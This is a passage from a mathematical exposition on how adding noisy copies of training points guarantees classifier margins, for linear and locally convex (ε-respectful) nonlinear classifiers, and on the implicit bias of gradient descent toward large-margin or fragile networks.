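r = √(100/(2 × 9.21)) · γ* ≈ 2.33γ*,

and the guaranteed margin is 0.0759r, or about 0.18γ*. At β = 2 the simple bound on separability promises nothing, because it allows each copy a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing H* and there are 20,000 copies. The exact size of the cap is much smaller, about 4 in a million, so all the copies stay on their own side about 93% of the time.

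The example still depends on C, whose value Rajput and colleagues do not give and which could be greater than the 100 copies per dimension used here. Hayakawa and colleagues avoid this problem by providing a bound with explicit constants. For spherical noise, let h be the height that a random displacement exceeds with probability 12d/N. The hull of N copies then contains a ball of radius 0.99h, except with probability below e^(−d). This radius is positive when N exceeds 24d. In the example, 12d/N is 0.12 and h is 0.118r, so the guaranteed margin is about 0.27γ*, roughly 1.5 times the theorem's figure.

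For large d, the exact radius is known. Bonnet and O'Reilly (2019), in *Facets of spherical random polytopes*, show that if N grows faster than d but more slowly than any exponential in d, the radius of the largest ball around the centre approaches

r · √(2 ln(N/d)/d),

four times the value in the theorem. (At d = 100 the true radius is still well below this limit.) If N = e^(ρd) for a constant ρ, the radius approaches r·√(1 − e^(−2ρ)). Half of r then requires ρ ≈ 0.144, so for d = 3,072 it takes about e^442 copies to put a ball of radius r/2 inside the hull. The ceiling showed that fewer than roughly e^384 cannot guarantee a margin of r/2.

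The sharp radius also confirms that the condition β > 1 is too weak. With β = 1.5 and N = d⁵, the ball around each true point has a radius of about 1.03γ* when d is large. Two such balls overlap if their centers are 2γ* apart, so no hyperplane can separate them.

### Why exponentially many points and n·d² points are both correct

Rajput and colleagues report that a margin close to γ* can require exponentially many added points, and that n·d² added points are enough for a constant fraction of γ*. The two results assume different noise lengths.

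The guaranteed margin is about r multiplied by √(ln N/d), a factor that shrinks as the dimension grows. With r = γ*, the only way to stop it shrinking is to let ln N grow in proportion to d, which makes N exponential. With r = √(d/(β ln N))·γ*, the noise is longer by almost exactly the factor that the margin loses. The dimension then cancels, leaving

α(S, S') ≥ (1/(2√2)) · √(ln(N/d)/(β ln N)) · γ*.

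For N = d², the ratio ln(N/d)/ln N is 1/2 in every dimension, so the margin is a fixed fraction of γ*.

The table applies this to 32 by 32 colour images (d = 3,072), with two true points and about 9.4 million noisy copies of each (N = d²). The guaranteed margins use the explicit bound of Hayakawa and colleagues, and the ceilings hold with 99% probability.

| Noise length r | Guaranteed margin | Ceiling on the margin | Are the data separable? |
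|---|---|---|---|
| γ* | 0.05γ* | 0.12γ* | Always |
| 4γ* | 0.19γ* | 0.47γ* | Almost certainly |
| 8γ* | 0.38γ* | 0.94γ* | With probability above 99.9% |
| 832γ* | None | None | Almost certainly not |

With r = 8γ*, about 19 million added points guarantee a margin of 0.38γ*. By the ceiling formula, the same margin with r = γ* would take about e^222 points, or roughly 10^96.

Adding more true points reduces the permitted noise length r only slightly, because n appears inside a logarithm. With 50,000 images instead of two, r can still be about 7γ*, which guarantees a margin of about 0.33γ*. The much bigger problem is the total number of copies, which is nearly 500 billion. Cutting N from d² to 100d guarantees a margin of about 0.15γ* and reduces the total to about 15 billion, but that is still about 300,000 copies per image.

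### Fewer than d² copies per point

Rajput and colleagues leave open whether n·d² is the right order for some data sets. Their own theorem implies a smaller count, although they do not derive it. Let N = d^(1+η) for any fixed η > 0. Then ln(N/d)/ln N equals η/(1 + η), and the guaranteed margin becomes

α(S, S') ≥ (1/(2√2)) · √(η/((1 + η)β)) · γ*.

This does not depend on d, so d^1.1 copies per point also give a constant fraction of γ*, about 0.075 for β near 2. The result requires d to be large enough that d^η exceeds C, and the number of true points, n, to grow at most polynomially with d. If n grew faster, β would have to grow too, which would reduce the permitted noise length.

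Replacing the theorem's radius with the sharp one from Bonnet and O'Reilly makes the fraction larger. For a fixed number of true points and β close to 2, the fraction approaches √(η/(1 + η)) as d grows. This limit is 0.30 for N = d^1.1, 0.71 for N = d² and 0.95 for N = d¹⁰. Polynomially many random copies can therefore bring the worst-case margin as close to γ* as desired.

For two true points, a number of copies proportional to d is enough. This is also a derivation, and it combines two known results for large d. It uses N = 10d copies of each point and r = 0.4√d·γ*.

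The first result concerns the ball inside the hull. Bonnet and O'Reilly find that when N is a fixed multiple of d, the hull's faces lie at distances of order r/√d from the centre, and they calculate the range of these distances. For N = 10d, the lower end is 0.55r/√d, which here equals 0.22γ*.

The second concerns separability. The two sets of copies behave like two Gaussian clusters. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) shows that such clusters are almost certainly separable below a threshold number of samples per dimension, and almost certainly not above it. The threshold approaches 2 when the noise is very large, as *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) notes, and rises as the noise gets smaller. For r = 0.4√d·γ* it is about 70, and the example uses only 20.

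So 20d added points guarantee a margin of about 0.22γ*. In this example about 0.6% of the copies cross H*, so H* no longer separates the data. A slightly tilted hyperplane still does, because there are enough dimensions to tilt it away from the few copies that crossed. The proof by Rajput and colleagues requires every copy to stay on the correct side of H*, so their noise must be shorter by a factor of √(ln N).

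No method can succeed with fewer than d + 1 points, so a count proportional to d is the best possible order for two true points. The same argument works for any fixed number of true points, with smaller constants, but it does not extend directly to a data set that grows with the dimension. More true points mean more copies per dimension, so r has to shrink by a factor of about √(ln n) to keep the data separable, and the margin shrinks with it. It is not known whether some constant multiple of n·d random copies always guarantees a constant fraction of γ*.

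### Choosing the noise length

Choosing r well requires at least a rough estimate of γ*, which is a milder version of the difficulty with the d + 1 designed points. Solving the quadratic program for γ* also gives the max-margin separator, which would make the noise unnecessary.

Using an r half as long as it could be halves the guarantee, but if r is too long, there is no separator and no guarantee. A linear program can check whether the augmented data are separable. Someone could therefore start with short noise, double its length until the check fails, and then go back one step. This would find a length within a factor of two of the longest usable one without calculating γ*.

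Theory leaves the result of this check open over a narrower range of r than the two theorems on separability suggest. In the example with d² copies of two images, H* still separates the data with 99% probability up to about r = 8.5γ*, while the theorem on lost separability applies only from 832γ*. The ball inside the copies lowers that upper limit to about 21γ*. Every separator of the augmented data must stay at least 0.0475r from the true points, but no separator of S has a margin above γ*, so the data cannot be separable once r exceeds about 21γ*. Unlike the theorem for two points, this argument applies to any linearly separable data set with both labels present. For large d, the sharp radius gives an upper end of √(d/(2 ln(N/d)))·γ*, and the lower end is about √(d/(2 ln(nN)))·γ*. With d² copies of each of a fixed number of points, the two ends differ only by a factor of √2.

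Clustered data need fewer copies. Rajput and colleagues show that copying only some of the true points is enough, provided every other true point is close to a selected one with the same label. If the hull of a selected point's copies contains a ball of radius ρ around that point, it contains a ball of radius ρ/2 around every point within ρ/2 of it. This halves the guaranteed margin, but the number of added points then depends on the number of clusters instead of on n. A thousand points in ten tight clusters would need 10N copies instead of 1,000N.

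However, the clusters have to be very tight. In the example with d = 100 and 10,000 copies per point, the theorem's radius ρ is 0.18γ*, so each point has to be within 0.09γ* of a selected one. Two photographs of the same kind of object would rarely be that close, although consecutive frames of a video might be.

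## Do the counts change for nonlinear classifiers?

Yes, the counts are higher for nonlinear classifiers. A total of d + 1 well-placed points can be enough for a linear classifier, but the nonlinear classifiers that Rajput and colleagues study need at least d + 1 added points in each class. If copies must stay near their originals, some data sets need d + 1 copies of every true point. These counts depend on an assumption about how a classifier behaves between training points, which measurements on image networks only partly support.

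### Why no finite number is enough without an assumption

If the learner may return any function from inputs to labels, no number of added copies guarantees a positive margin. Pick a positive true point x, and let η be the distance from x to the nearest other training point. A function can fit all the training data while labeling x positive and every other point closer than η to x negative, which gives it a margin of zero. Adding copies can shrink η but can't make it zero, so such a function always exists. Requiring a smooth score doesn't help by itself, because a smooth score can still be negative in a small region as close to x as we like.

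A linear separator cannot do this inside the convex hull of a class, because it has to give every input there the same label. Rajput and colleagues keep a local version of that property. They call a classifier ε-respectful if, for every group of same-label training points that fits in a ball of radius ε, it gives that label to the group's whole convex hull. The margin is now the distance from the nearest true point to the region with the wrong label. Every input has a definite label, so the convention about points lying on a hyperplane no longer matters.

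A larger ε makes the assumption stronger. At ε = 0 the only groups are single points, so every classifier that fits the data is ε-respectful. At ε = ∞ the classifier must give one label to the convex hull of each class. Strict linear separators are ε-respectful for every ε.

The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. It is ε-respectful for any ε below D/2, where D is the smallest distance between two true points with opposite labels. If an input lies in the hull of a group with circumradius at most ε, some member of the group is within ε of it. Every point of the other class is at least D from that member and therefore more than D/2 from the input, so the closest training point has the group's label.

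The definition also covers data that no line can separate. For example, with positive points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), D = 2 and each same-label pair has a circumradius of √2. For any smaller ε, the assumption constrains only the four points. At ε = √2, it also requires each diagonal of the square to have the same label as its endpoints. The diagonals cross at the origin, which would need both labels, so no classifier can satisfy the assumption.

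### At least d + 1 points in each class

The worst ε-respectful classifier for the positive class labels as little as possible positive. It must give a positive label to the hull of every positive group with circumradius at most ε. The union of these hulls is the positive forced region, and the classifier labels everything outside it negative. This classifier is ε-respectful and fits the data as long as the forced regions of the two classes do not meet. The guaranteed margin at a positive true point is therefore its distance to the edge of the positive forced region if the point lies strictly inside, and zero otherwise.

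No corner of the hull of all the positive points, true and added, can lie strictly inside the forced region. So if every positive true point has a positive margin, all the corners are added points. A hull with any interior in d dimensions has at least d + 1 corners. The same argument applies to the negative class, so at least 2(d + 1) added points are needed for every value of ε.

In the five-point example from the linear case, with the added points 0.1 off the axis, every linear separator had a margin of at least 0.883. A nonlinear classifier can have zero margin on the same points. The positive points, (1, 0), (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), form a triangle with the true point (1, 0) at one corner. A classifier that labels this triangle positive and everything else negative is ε-respectful for every ε, but its boundary passes through the true point. This is possible because the added points restrict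 the boundary only on one side of the true point, and a nonlinear boundary can go around to the other side.

If ε = ∞ and some hyperplane strictly separates the true points, 2(d + 1) added points are also enough, however many true points there are. We can guarantee a margin as close to γ* as we like by enclosing each class in a large simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle, with one face just short of the max-margin hyperplane and the others far away. Like the linear construction with d + 1 points, this requires knowing the max-margin hyperplane first.

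### Copies that stay near their originals

Now suppose every copy must lie within r of its original and ε is finite. If the true points are far apart, no group can include copies of two different points, so each true point needs its own d + 1 copies. Rajput and colleagues use this argument to prove that for any n, r and finite ε, some data set of n points needs at least n(d + 1) copies. Their spacing of more than ε + 2r between true points is slightly too small, because two points up to 2ε apart have a circumradius of at most ε. A spacing of more than 2ε + 2r fixes the proof.

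They also show that n(d + 1) copies are enough when r ≤ ε, by surrounding each true point with a simplex. In the plane, this can be the equilateral triangle used earlier, with its corners at distance r from the true point. Its circumradius r is at most ε, so any ε-respectful classifier must give the whole triangle one label. As in the linear case, this keeps the boundary at least r/2 from the true point.

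With r = 0.4 and ε = 0.45, three copies of each of the four points on the square, 12 in all, guarantee a margin of 0.2, even though the data have no linear separator. With 11 copies, some point would have at most two, and its margin could be zero.

These 12 copies also show that Theorem 9, which gives the lower bound, contains a misprint. As printed, it covers every |S'| ≤ n(d + 1), so it would rule out a guarantee from exactly n(d + 1) copies, but Theorem 10 provides such a guarantee. The appendix proof of Theorem 9 shows only that a positive margin requires at least d + 1 copies around each point, which excludes counts below n(d + 1). The inequality in Theorem 9 should be |S'| < n(d + 1).

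The simplex guarantees only a very small margin in high dimensions. The largest ball around the true point that fits inside it has radius r/d, and no other placement of d + 1 copies within distance r does better. For a 32 by 32 colour image, with d = 3,072, the guaranteed margin is about 0.0003r. Using 2d copies, with one moved up and one moved down by r along each coordinate, raises the margin to r/√d, or about 0.018r. Each copy then changes one colour value of one pixel, and the method needs no knowledge of the other data.

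### Why the copies must not be too far away

The condition r ≤ ε is there because copies that surround a point at distance r have a circumradius of r. If ε is smaller than r, the assumption does not cover them as one group. Rajput and colleagues also state a lemma that when r exceeds ε, some data sets allow a zero margin for any copies within distance r. The lemma is too strong as printed, because copies within distance r include copies closer than ε, and Theorem 10 shows that those can guarantee a positive margin.

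The condition isn't exact even when every copy is at distance r, because the true point can belong to a group too. If six copies form a regular hexagon around the true point, then it and any two neighbouring copies form an equilateral triangle with a circumradius of 0.58r. An ε of 0.58r is therefore enough to force the right label on all six triangles, which together fill the hexagon.

If r exceeds 2ε, an isolated point has no guarantee. Any group containing the point and one of its copies has a circumradius of at least r/2, which exceeds ε, and groups of copies without the point stay some distance away from it. For random copies in high dimensions, the true limit on r is close to ε. Filling the space around a point takes groups of at least d copies. Unless the number of copies is exponential in d, each such group has a circumradius close to r, because random displacements are nearly perpendicular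 to one another.

### The margin from random noise

The ball argument for spherical noise also works for nonlinear classifiers, with almost no change. Rajput and colleagues prove that if r ≤ ε and N, the number of copies of each true point, is at least a constant multiple of d, then every ε-respectful classifier of the augmented data has at least the margin from the linear case, (1/(2√2)) · √(ln(N/d)/d) · r, with probability at least 1 − ne^(−d). The copies of one point fit in a ball of radius r ≤ ε, so the classifier must give their convex hull a single label. The true points need not be linearly separable.

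For two true points with opposite labels, they also prove an upper bound. If N > d and any ε-respectful classifier exists, then with high probability one of them has a margin of at most

√(C₁ ln(2N/d)/d) · r

for a constant C₁. The classifier that achieves it is positive on the hull of the positive copies and negative everywhere else. Apart from constants, the two bounds match. When r ≤ ε, the worst-case margin in this example is in fact exactly the radius of the largest ball around a true point that fits inside the hull of its copies, so the sharp formula of Bonnet and O'Reilly applies to it directly.

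Rajput and colleagues show that some ε-respectful classifier fits the augmented data whenever r ≤ ε < D/4, so the guarantee is not empty. Copies within r of their originals reduce the distance between the classes from D to no less than D − 2r. The condition keeps ε below half of D − 2r, which makes the nearest-neighbour classifier on the augmented data ε-respectful. They note that the condition may be stricter than necessary and leave the exact range open.

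Because r must stay below D/4 here, the upper bound again allows a margin of a constant fraction of D only if N grows exponentially with d. In the linear case, polynomially many copies were enough for a margin of a constant fraction of γ* because the noise could be much longer than γ*.

In the earlier example of two 32 by 32 colour images with d² copies of each, the hull of each set of copies contains a ball of radius 0.0475r. Since D = 2γ* for two points, r stays below 0.5γ*, and the guaranteed margin is at most about 0.024γ*. For linear classifiers, noise of length 8γ* guaranteed a margin of 0.38γ*. It guarantees the same margin for ε-respectful classifiers only if ε is at least 8γ*, which is four times the distance between the two images.

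When ε = ∞ and the data is linearly separable, the whole linear result still holds, including the count of n·d² copies for a constant fraction of γ*. For intermediate values of ε, the count depends on the size of the same-label clusters that the classifier treats as units.

### Are neural networks constant between same-label images?

To motivate the definition, Rajput and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks often keep the same label along the straight line between two images of a class. The evidence comes from *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017; published 2018). For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a random weighted average of two images with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more images usually did not. In each of three tests with 1,000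 pairs, Fawzi and colleagues always found an approximately straight path between the two images that kept the label. They concluded that the region assigned to each label is connected but not convex.

The assumption requires every point of the hull, including the straight line between two points, to keep the label, so a connected region isn't enough. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 11% of the lines checked between correctly classified test images of ships left the ship class at some point.

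Violations are much more common in recent measurements on larger groups. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, took four images with the same predicted label and built a surface between them. Every point on the initial surface is a weighted average of the four images, so it lies in their hull. They checked the predicted label on a grid of points across this surface, for 1,000 sets of images in each of six ImageNet networks. The whole grid had the same label as the four images in only 6.5% of sets for the worst network, DenseNet-121, and 41.5% for the best, Swin-T. So in every network, most sets had a point in their hull with a different label.

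Their figures for CIFAR-100, a data set of 32 by 32 images, show why an average can mislead. About 82% of the points on the initial surface kept the label in trained networks, compared with 7% in adjusted networks with random weights. Yet in a separate sample with one surface per class, only 4% of the surfaces kept the label at every grid point after training. The assumption allows no exceptions, and a single misclassified pocket beside a true point is enough to remove that point's margin.

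*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) also supports this conclusion, though less directly. It measured the loss of an ImageNet network along straight lines between 5,000 pairs of same-class images. The median peak loss was 1.79, which corresponds to a probability of about 17% for the correct class at the worst point. With 1,000 classes, 17% could still be the highest probability, so the losses don't show how many of the lines cross into another class. In the paper's worked examples, a small detour avoided the peak.

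*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) examines planes through three training images of the same class in CIFAR-10, a similar data set with ten classes. The network divided the planes into separate class regions, and the average number of regions rose and fell with test error as the network's size varied. The sampled rectangle extends beyond the triangle formed by the images, so some of the fragments lie outside the hull. The link with test error still matters for a guarantee that covers every classifier fitting the data, because such classifiers can differ greatly in how they label the space between training points.

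The assumption can fail because of how the networks are structured. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) note in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that a network built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, cuts the input space into convex pieces and joins many of them into each class region. A union of convex pieces need not be convex. In the last hidden layer the regions are convex, because only a linear classifier follows it. The assumption therefore holds there for every ε, but the hulls and distances are computed from internal features instead of pixels.

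### From whole images to noisy copies

All these experiments mix different photographs, whereas the theorems concern mixtures of noisy copies of one image, which are much closer together. In a further test on one network, Swaminathan and Akgün compared sets of images whose typical separation was about 59, 77 or 115 grey levels per pixel. The whole initial surface kept its label in 22%, 19% and 26% of cases, respectively. Bringing the images closer together made no clear difference over this range, but even 59 grey levels is much more than the slight noise that a robustness guarantee usually concerns.

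Averaging several photographs produces a blur unlike any of them, while averaging many noisy copies of one photograph cancels most of the noise and gives an image closer to the original, which the network has learned to label correctly. A network could therefore pass the test on mixtures of noisy copies even if it fails on mixtures of photographs.

A straight line between two images can also be a lenient test of the assumption, because it largely avoids the directions in which the decision boundary bends. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary near an image is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that different images share many of the curved directions. For a small CIFAR-10 network, they measured how much of a displacement's length lay within the 200 most curved shared directions. The share was 0.10 for the difference between two images, 0.25 for random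 noise and 0.64 for adversarial perturbations.

The direction in which the boundary bends matters because hulls of nearby points tend to stay inside a class region that bulges outwards but may not stay inside one that is dented. The 2017 paper does not settle which way it bends. Its text gives the boundary near natural images a negative average curvature, while its table reports a positive one for 97% of the images in the same small network.

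Some evidence comes from earlier work on random noise by Fawzi and colleagues. They showed that the factor of √d between the size of random noise needed to change a label and the distance to the boundary also holds for nonlinear classifiers, if the boundary is sufficiently flat. Deep image networks matched this factor closely, so the boundary behaves much like a hyperplane along typical random directions. Such a test could still miss a small misclassified region beside an image, because few random directions would hit it.

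If a network respects only groups smaller than the noise, the margin theorem no longer applies. The noisy copies may surround the image and all be classified correctly, while the network's classification changes very close to the original. Reducing the noise length to ε restores the guarantee but shrinks the margin in proportion.

One can test the assumption on a network that fits all the noisy copies of an image. If the hull of these copies contains a ball of radius ρ around the image, any adversarial example closer than ρ proves that the network is not ε-respectful at ε = r. The copies must surround the image for the test to work, which takes at least 150,529 copies for a 224 by 224 colour image. About 301,000 random copies have an even chance of surrounding it. If training adds one fresh noisy copy of each image per pass through the data, an isolated image has no guaranteed margin before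 pass 150,529, even if the network satisfies the assumption.

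## If the model is trained by gradient descent, is augmentation still needed?

A linear classifier trained by gradient descent usually doesn't need augmentation. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin separator without any added points, although gaining the last part of the margin can take an extremely large number of steps. For neural networks, gradient descent alone may not be enough. In some two-layer networks, it provably ends at a classifier that a small perturbation can cause to misclassify, even though a much more robust network of the same kind fits the same data. Adding random noisy copies of the training points does not necessarily fix this.

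The counts in the previous sections cover every classifier that fits the training data. Gradient descent lowers a smooth loss in small steps from some starting point, and this favours some of those classifiers over others. Researchers call this preference implicit bias.

### Why gradient descent favours a large margin

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The score of a training point x with label y is y⟨w, x⟩, where w is the weight vector. The exponential loss on that point is e^(−score), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is almost the same once the score is large. On separable data neither loss has a minimum, because scaling up any w that separates the data lowers the loss. Under gradient descent w therefore grows forever, and only its direction matters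 for the predictions.

Under the exponential loss, each training point pushes w in the direction yx with strength e^(−score), so a point with a score of 10 pushes about 22,000 times as hard as one with a score of 20. As w grows, the points closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the push, and w becomes a sum of positive multiples of those points alone. These are the optimality conditions of the hard-margin support vector machine, so the direction of w approaches that of the max-margin separator.

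The same mechanism makes the process slow. If the lowest score is s, it grows at a rate proportional to e^(−s), which means that s grows like ln t after t steps. Soudry and colleagues prove that

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the support vector machine's solution and has length 1/γ*. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded, but its share of w shrinks only like 1/ln t. The gap between the current margin and γ* shrinks at that rate too, while the loss falls much faster, like 1/t.

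Whether training reaches the max-margin separator depends on the loss and the optimiser. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that losses with heavier tails need not lead to it. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the popular optimiser Adam had not reached it after two million passes through the data.

Even the way the constant b is included affects which separator gradient descent finds. The usual way is to give every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, and gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². For a positive point at (3, 2) and a negative one at (1, 2), the best separator is the vertical line halfway between them, with a margin of 1. Gradient descent instead tends towards w = (1, −0.8) and b = −0.4, a tilted line with a margin of 0.78. If the origin is moved to the midpoint of the two points, gradient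 descent tends towards the vertical line.

### How many steps a small margin takes

An unbalanced data set illustrates what a rate of 1/ln t means in practice. It has 100 positive points at 0.1 on a line and one negative point at −0.1, so γ* = 0.1 and the best threshold is 0. Gradient descent on the average exponential loss starts from w = b = 0 and uses a step size of 1.

At first the positive points dominate, and they push b upwards until the two classes balance, which happens when 100e^(−b) = e^b, or b = 2.30. The threshold is at −b/w, so it starts on the wrong side of the negative point and moves towards 0 only as w grows. Solving for w gives a margin of about

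γ* · (1 − 2.30 / ln(1 + 0.198γ*²t)).

| Margin reached | Steps with γ* = 0.1 | Steps with γ* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 4,500 | 450,000 |
| 50% of γ* | 50,000 | 5 million |
| 75% of γ* | 5 million | 500 million |
| 90% of γ* | 5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 99% of γ* | 5 × 10¹⁰² | 5 × 10¹⁰⁴ |

Making the classes ten times closer multiplies the number of steps by 100. That increase is large but manageable, and some of it is unavoidable, because *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, any gradient-based method needs on the order of 1/γ*² steps just to find a separator. Closing the last few percent of the gap, however, takes exponentially long.

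Copying the negative point 100 times balances the classes, so b stays at 0 and the threshold is correct after one step. Exact copies add no new constraint, so the worst-case margin over all separators is unchanged. They help only because each copy adds to the gradient, and giving the negative point 100 times the weight in the loss would have the same effect.

The starting point can cause a similar delay. Charles and colleagues consider a single positive point at (1, 0) and start gradient descent at w = (0, c). The data never change the second coordinate, so the first has to outgrow it, and reaching a margin of m takes about e^(mc/√(1 − m²)) steps. For m = 0.9 and c = 10, that is about 900 million. (Their theorem gives the exponent as c/(1 − m), which is too large. For m = 0.9 and c = 1 it implies at least 22,000 steps, but a direct calculation reaches the margin in nine.)

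For linear models, there are faster ways to reach the maximum margin than plain gradient descent. One can solve the quadratic program directly, or divide each gradient by the current loss, which Soudry and colleagues report improves the convergence rate to about ln t/√t. Gradient descent also converges much faster on adversarially perturbed points than on clean ones.

Added points can even reduce the margin on S, because gradient descent tends towards the max-margin separator of the enlarged data, not of S. Suppose S has a negative point at (−1, 0) and a positive point at (1, 0). Adding a positive copy at (0.5, 0) moves the limiting separator from the vertical line through the origin to the one through (−0.25, 0), and the margin on S falls from 1 to 0.75.

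### Noise as a penalty

Training on noisy copies also acts much like adding a penalty to the loss, because the learner minimises the average loss over the copies. The worst-case count leaves out this effect.

Suppose a model outputs a number f(x), the loss is (f(x) − y)², and the noise ξ has mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, independently. (Spherical noise of length r has σ² = r²/d.) For small noise,

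f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), ξ⟩ + ½ξᵀHξ,

where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the input and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Squaring the error and averaging over ξ removes the terms of odd order and leaves

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) · trace(H).

The last term can be negative without limit, so the full expression is awkward to minimise directly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that, for training, the two extra terms can be replaced with a penalty that is never negative. The reason is easy to see when the model fits the labels, because f(x) − y is then zero and only the penalty on the gradient remains. A small gradient means that small changes to the input have little effect on the output.

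For a linear model, f(x) = ⟨w, x⟩ + b, the gradient is w and H is zero, so the average is exactly

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that this is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) finds a weighted version of the same penalty in a model with nonlinear features.

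The penalty requires far fewer copies than a guarantee because all the images contribute to one average. The total number of copies has to exceed the dimension d, whereas the guarantee requires more than d copies of each isolated image. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, d = 3,072. With 50,000 such images and a single noisy copy of each, the average of ⟨w, ξ⟩² over the copies is typically between 0.57 and 1.56 times σ²‖w‖², whatever the direction of w.

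A smaller ‖w‖ does not necessarily mean a larger margin. The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, and a penalty can shrink both |f(x)| and ‖w‖ by the same factor. For two points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), ridge regression gives w = (1/(1 + σ²), 0). Increasing the noise variance σ² shortens w but does not move the boundary.

With the exponential loss, Gaussian noise multiplies the loss by e^(σ²‖w‖²/2), so the penalised problem has a finite minimum. In the unbalanced example above, the classifier at that minimum has a margin of γ*(1 − 2.30σ²/γ*²). Noise with σ = 0.2γ* gives 91% of γ*. If σ exceeds 0.66γ*, the minimiser labels the negative true point positive, because misclassifying that point adds less to the total loss than a larger w would. Unlike a guarantee for every fit, a penalty only changes which classifier has the lowest total loss, and that classifier may have a poor margin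 or none at all.

### When a penalty equals worst-case training

There is one setting in which a penalty on ‖w‖ corresponds exactly to protection against an adversary. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider the hinge loss, max(1 − y(⟨w, x⟩ + b), 0), and an adversary who may move the training points by a total distance of c. If the data are not linearly separable, then for every w and b,

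worst total loss after the moves = total loss on the original points + c‖w‖.

The right-hand side is what a norm-regularised support vector machine minimises, so the two training problems have the same solutions. The proof is short:

1. Moving a point by a distance δ raises its hinge loss by at most δ‖w‖. The moves add up to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖.
2. Because the data are not separable, every w and b misclassify some point. That point's loss is already positive, so moving it further in the wrong direction raises the loss at the full rate. Spending all of c on it achieves the bound.

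The second step fails on separable data, which is the case that matters for margins. For example, suppose two points lie at −1 and 1 on a line, with w = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5. Both scores are 2, and moving either point by 0.5 lowers its score only to 1, so the worst-case hinge loss is 0, but the penalised loss is 1. Xu and colleagues note that the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss when the data are separable.

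The budget is also much smaller than in the usual definition of robustness. The adversary must divide c among all the points, so with 1,000 images and c = 1, it can move each image by only 0.001 if it moves them all equally. The margin concerns an adversary who can move every point by the full radius.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study that stronger adversary with the exponential loss. They find that worst-case training is equivalent to a norm penalty only if the perturbation radius r exceeds γ*, in which case no linear classifier can resist every perturbation. If r is below γ*, the worst-case loss has no finite minimiser, like the ordinary loss on separable data.

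### Networks that settle on a fragile solution

Gradient descent has a margin-maximising bias in many neural networks too, but the margin it favours is a different one. Consider a two-layer network,

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ + bⱼ),

in which each term of the sum is a neuron, and let θ be the list of all its weights. Lyu and Li, followed by Ji and Telgarsky, showed what happens if training with the exponential or logistic loss fits all the data and the steps are infinitesimally small, an idealisation called gradient flow. The direction of θ converges to one that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions for this problem: minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yf(x) ≥ 1 at every training point.

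In a linear classifier, a small ‖w‖ with scores of at least 1 means a large distance to the boundary. In a network, small weights and a large distance can conflict, as an example from Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, shows. There are d training points, and the i-th has √d in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Half are positive and half negative. Two networks fit them, each with one neuron per training point:

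- *The robust network* has biases of −1, so each neuron responds only near its own point. Changing any label takes a perturbation longer than √d/2.
- *The fragile network* has biases of 0 and weights half as large in the first layer. It gives every training point the same score as the robust network does, but each point now sits exactly where all the other neurons begin to respond. A small push towards all the negative points at once activates d/2 negative neurons, and together they outvote the positive one. A push of length 2√2 takes the score from 1 to −1.

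For d = 3,072, the robust network resists perturbations up to length 27.7, while the fragile one fails at length 2.83. The fragile network has smaller weights, so it does better on the problem that gradient flow works toward solving.

Vardi and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. For n nearly perpendicular training points of length √d, with a fixed share in each class, every solution that gradient flow can reach is vulnerable to a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/n). The same direction works for every training point, with its sign reversed for the other class. This holds for any starting point and any number of neurons, even though some network fits the same data and resists perturbations of order √d.

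The proof holds only when n is at most about d, or about √d for random points. Experiments went beyond this limit, using as many as d^1.5 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. A single short perturbation changed the label of every point whose score was within 10% of the network's minimum, which included at least 92% of the training points. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

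*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to new inputs and larger training sets. The data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies almost all new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its prediction on almost any of them. Another two-layer network is robust to perturbations up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, even the nearest-neighbour rule is more robust than the trained network.

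*Feature Averaging* (2024) traces the weakness to what individual neurons learn. When trained by gradient descent on similar data, each neuron tends to learn a weighted average of many cluster centres instead of a single centre. This makes the output sensitive to movement in many directions at once.

### Slow convergence to a robust network

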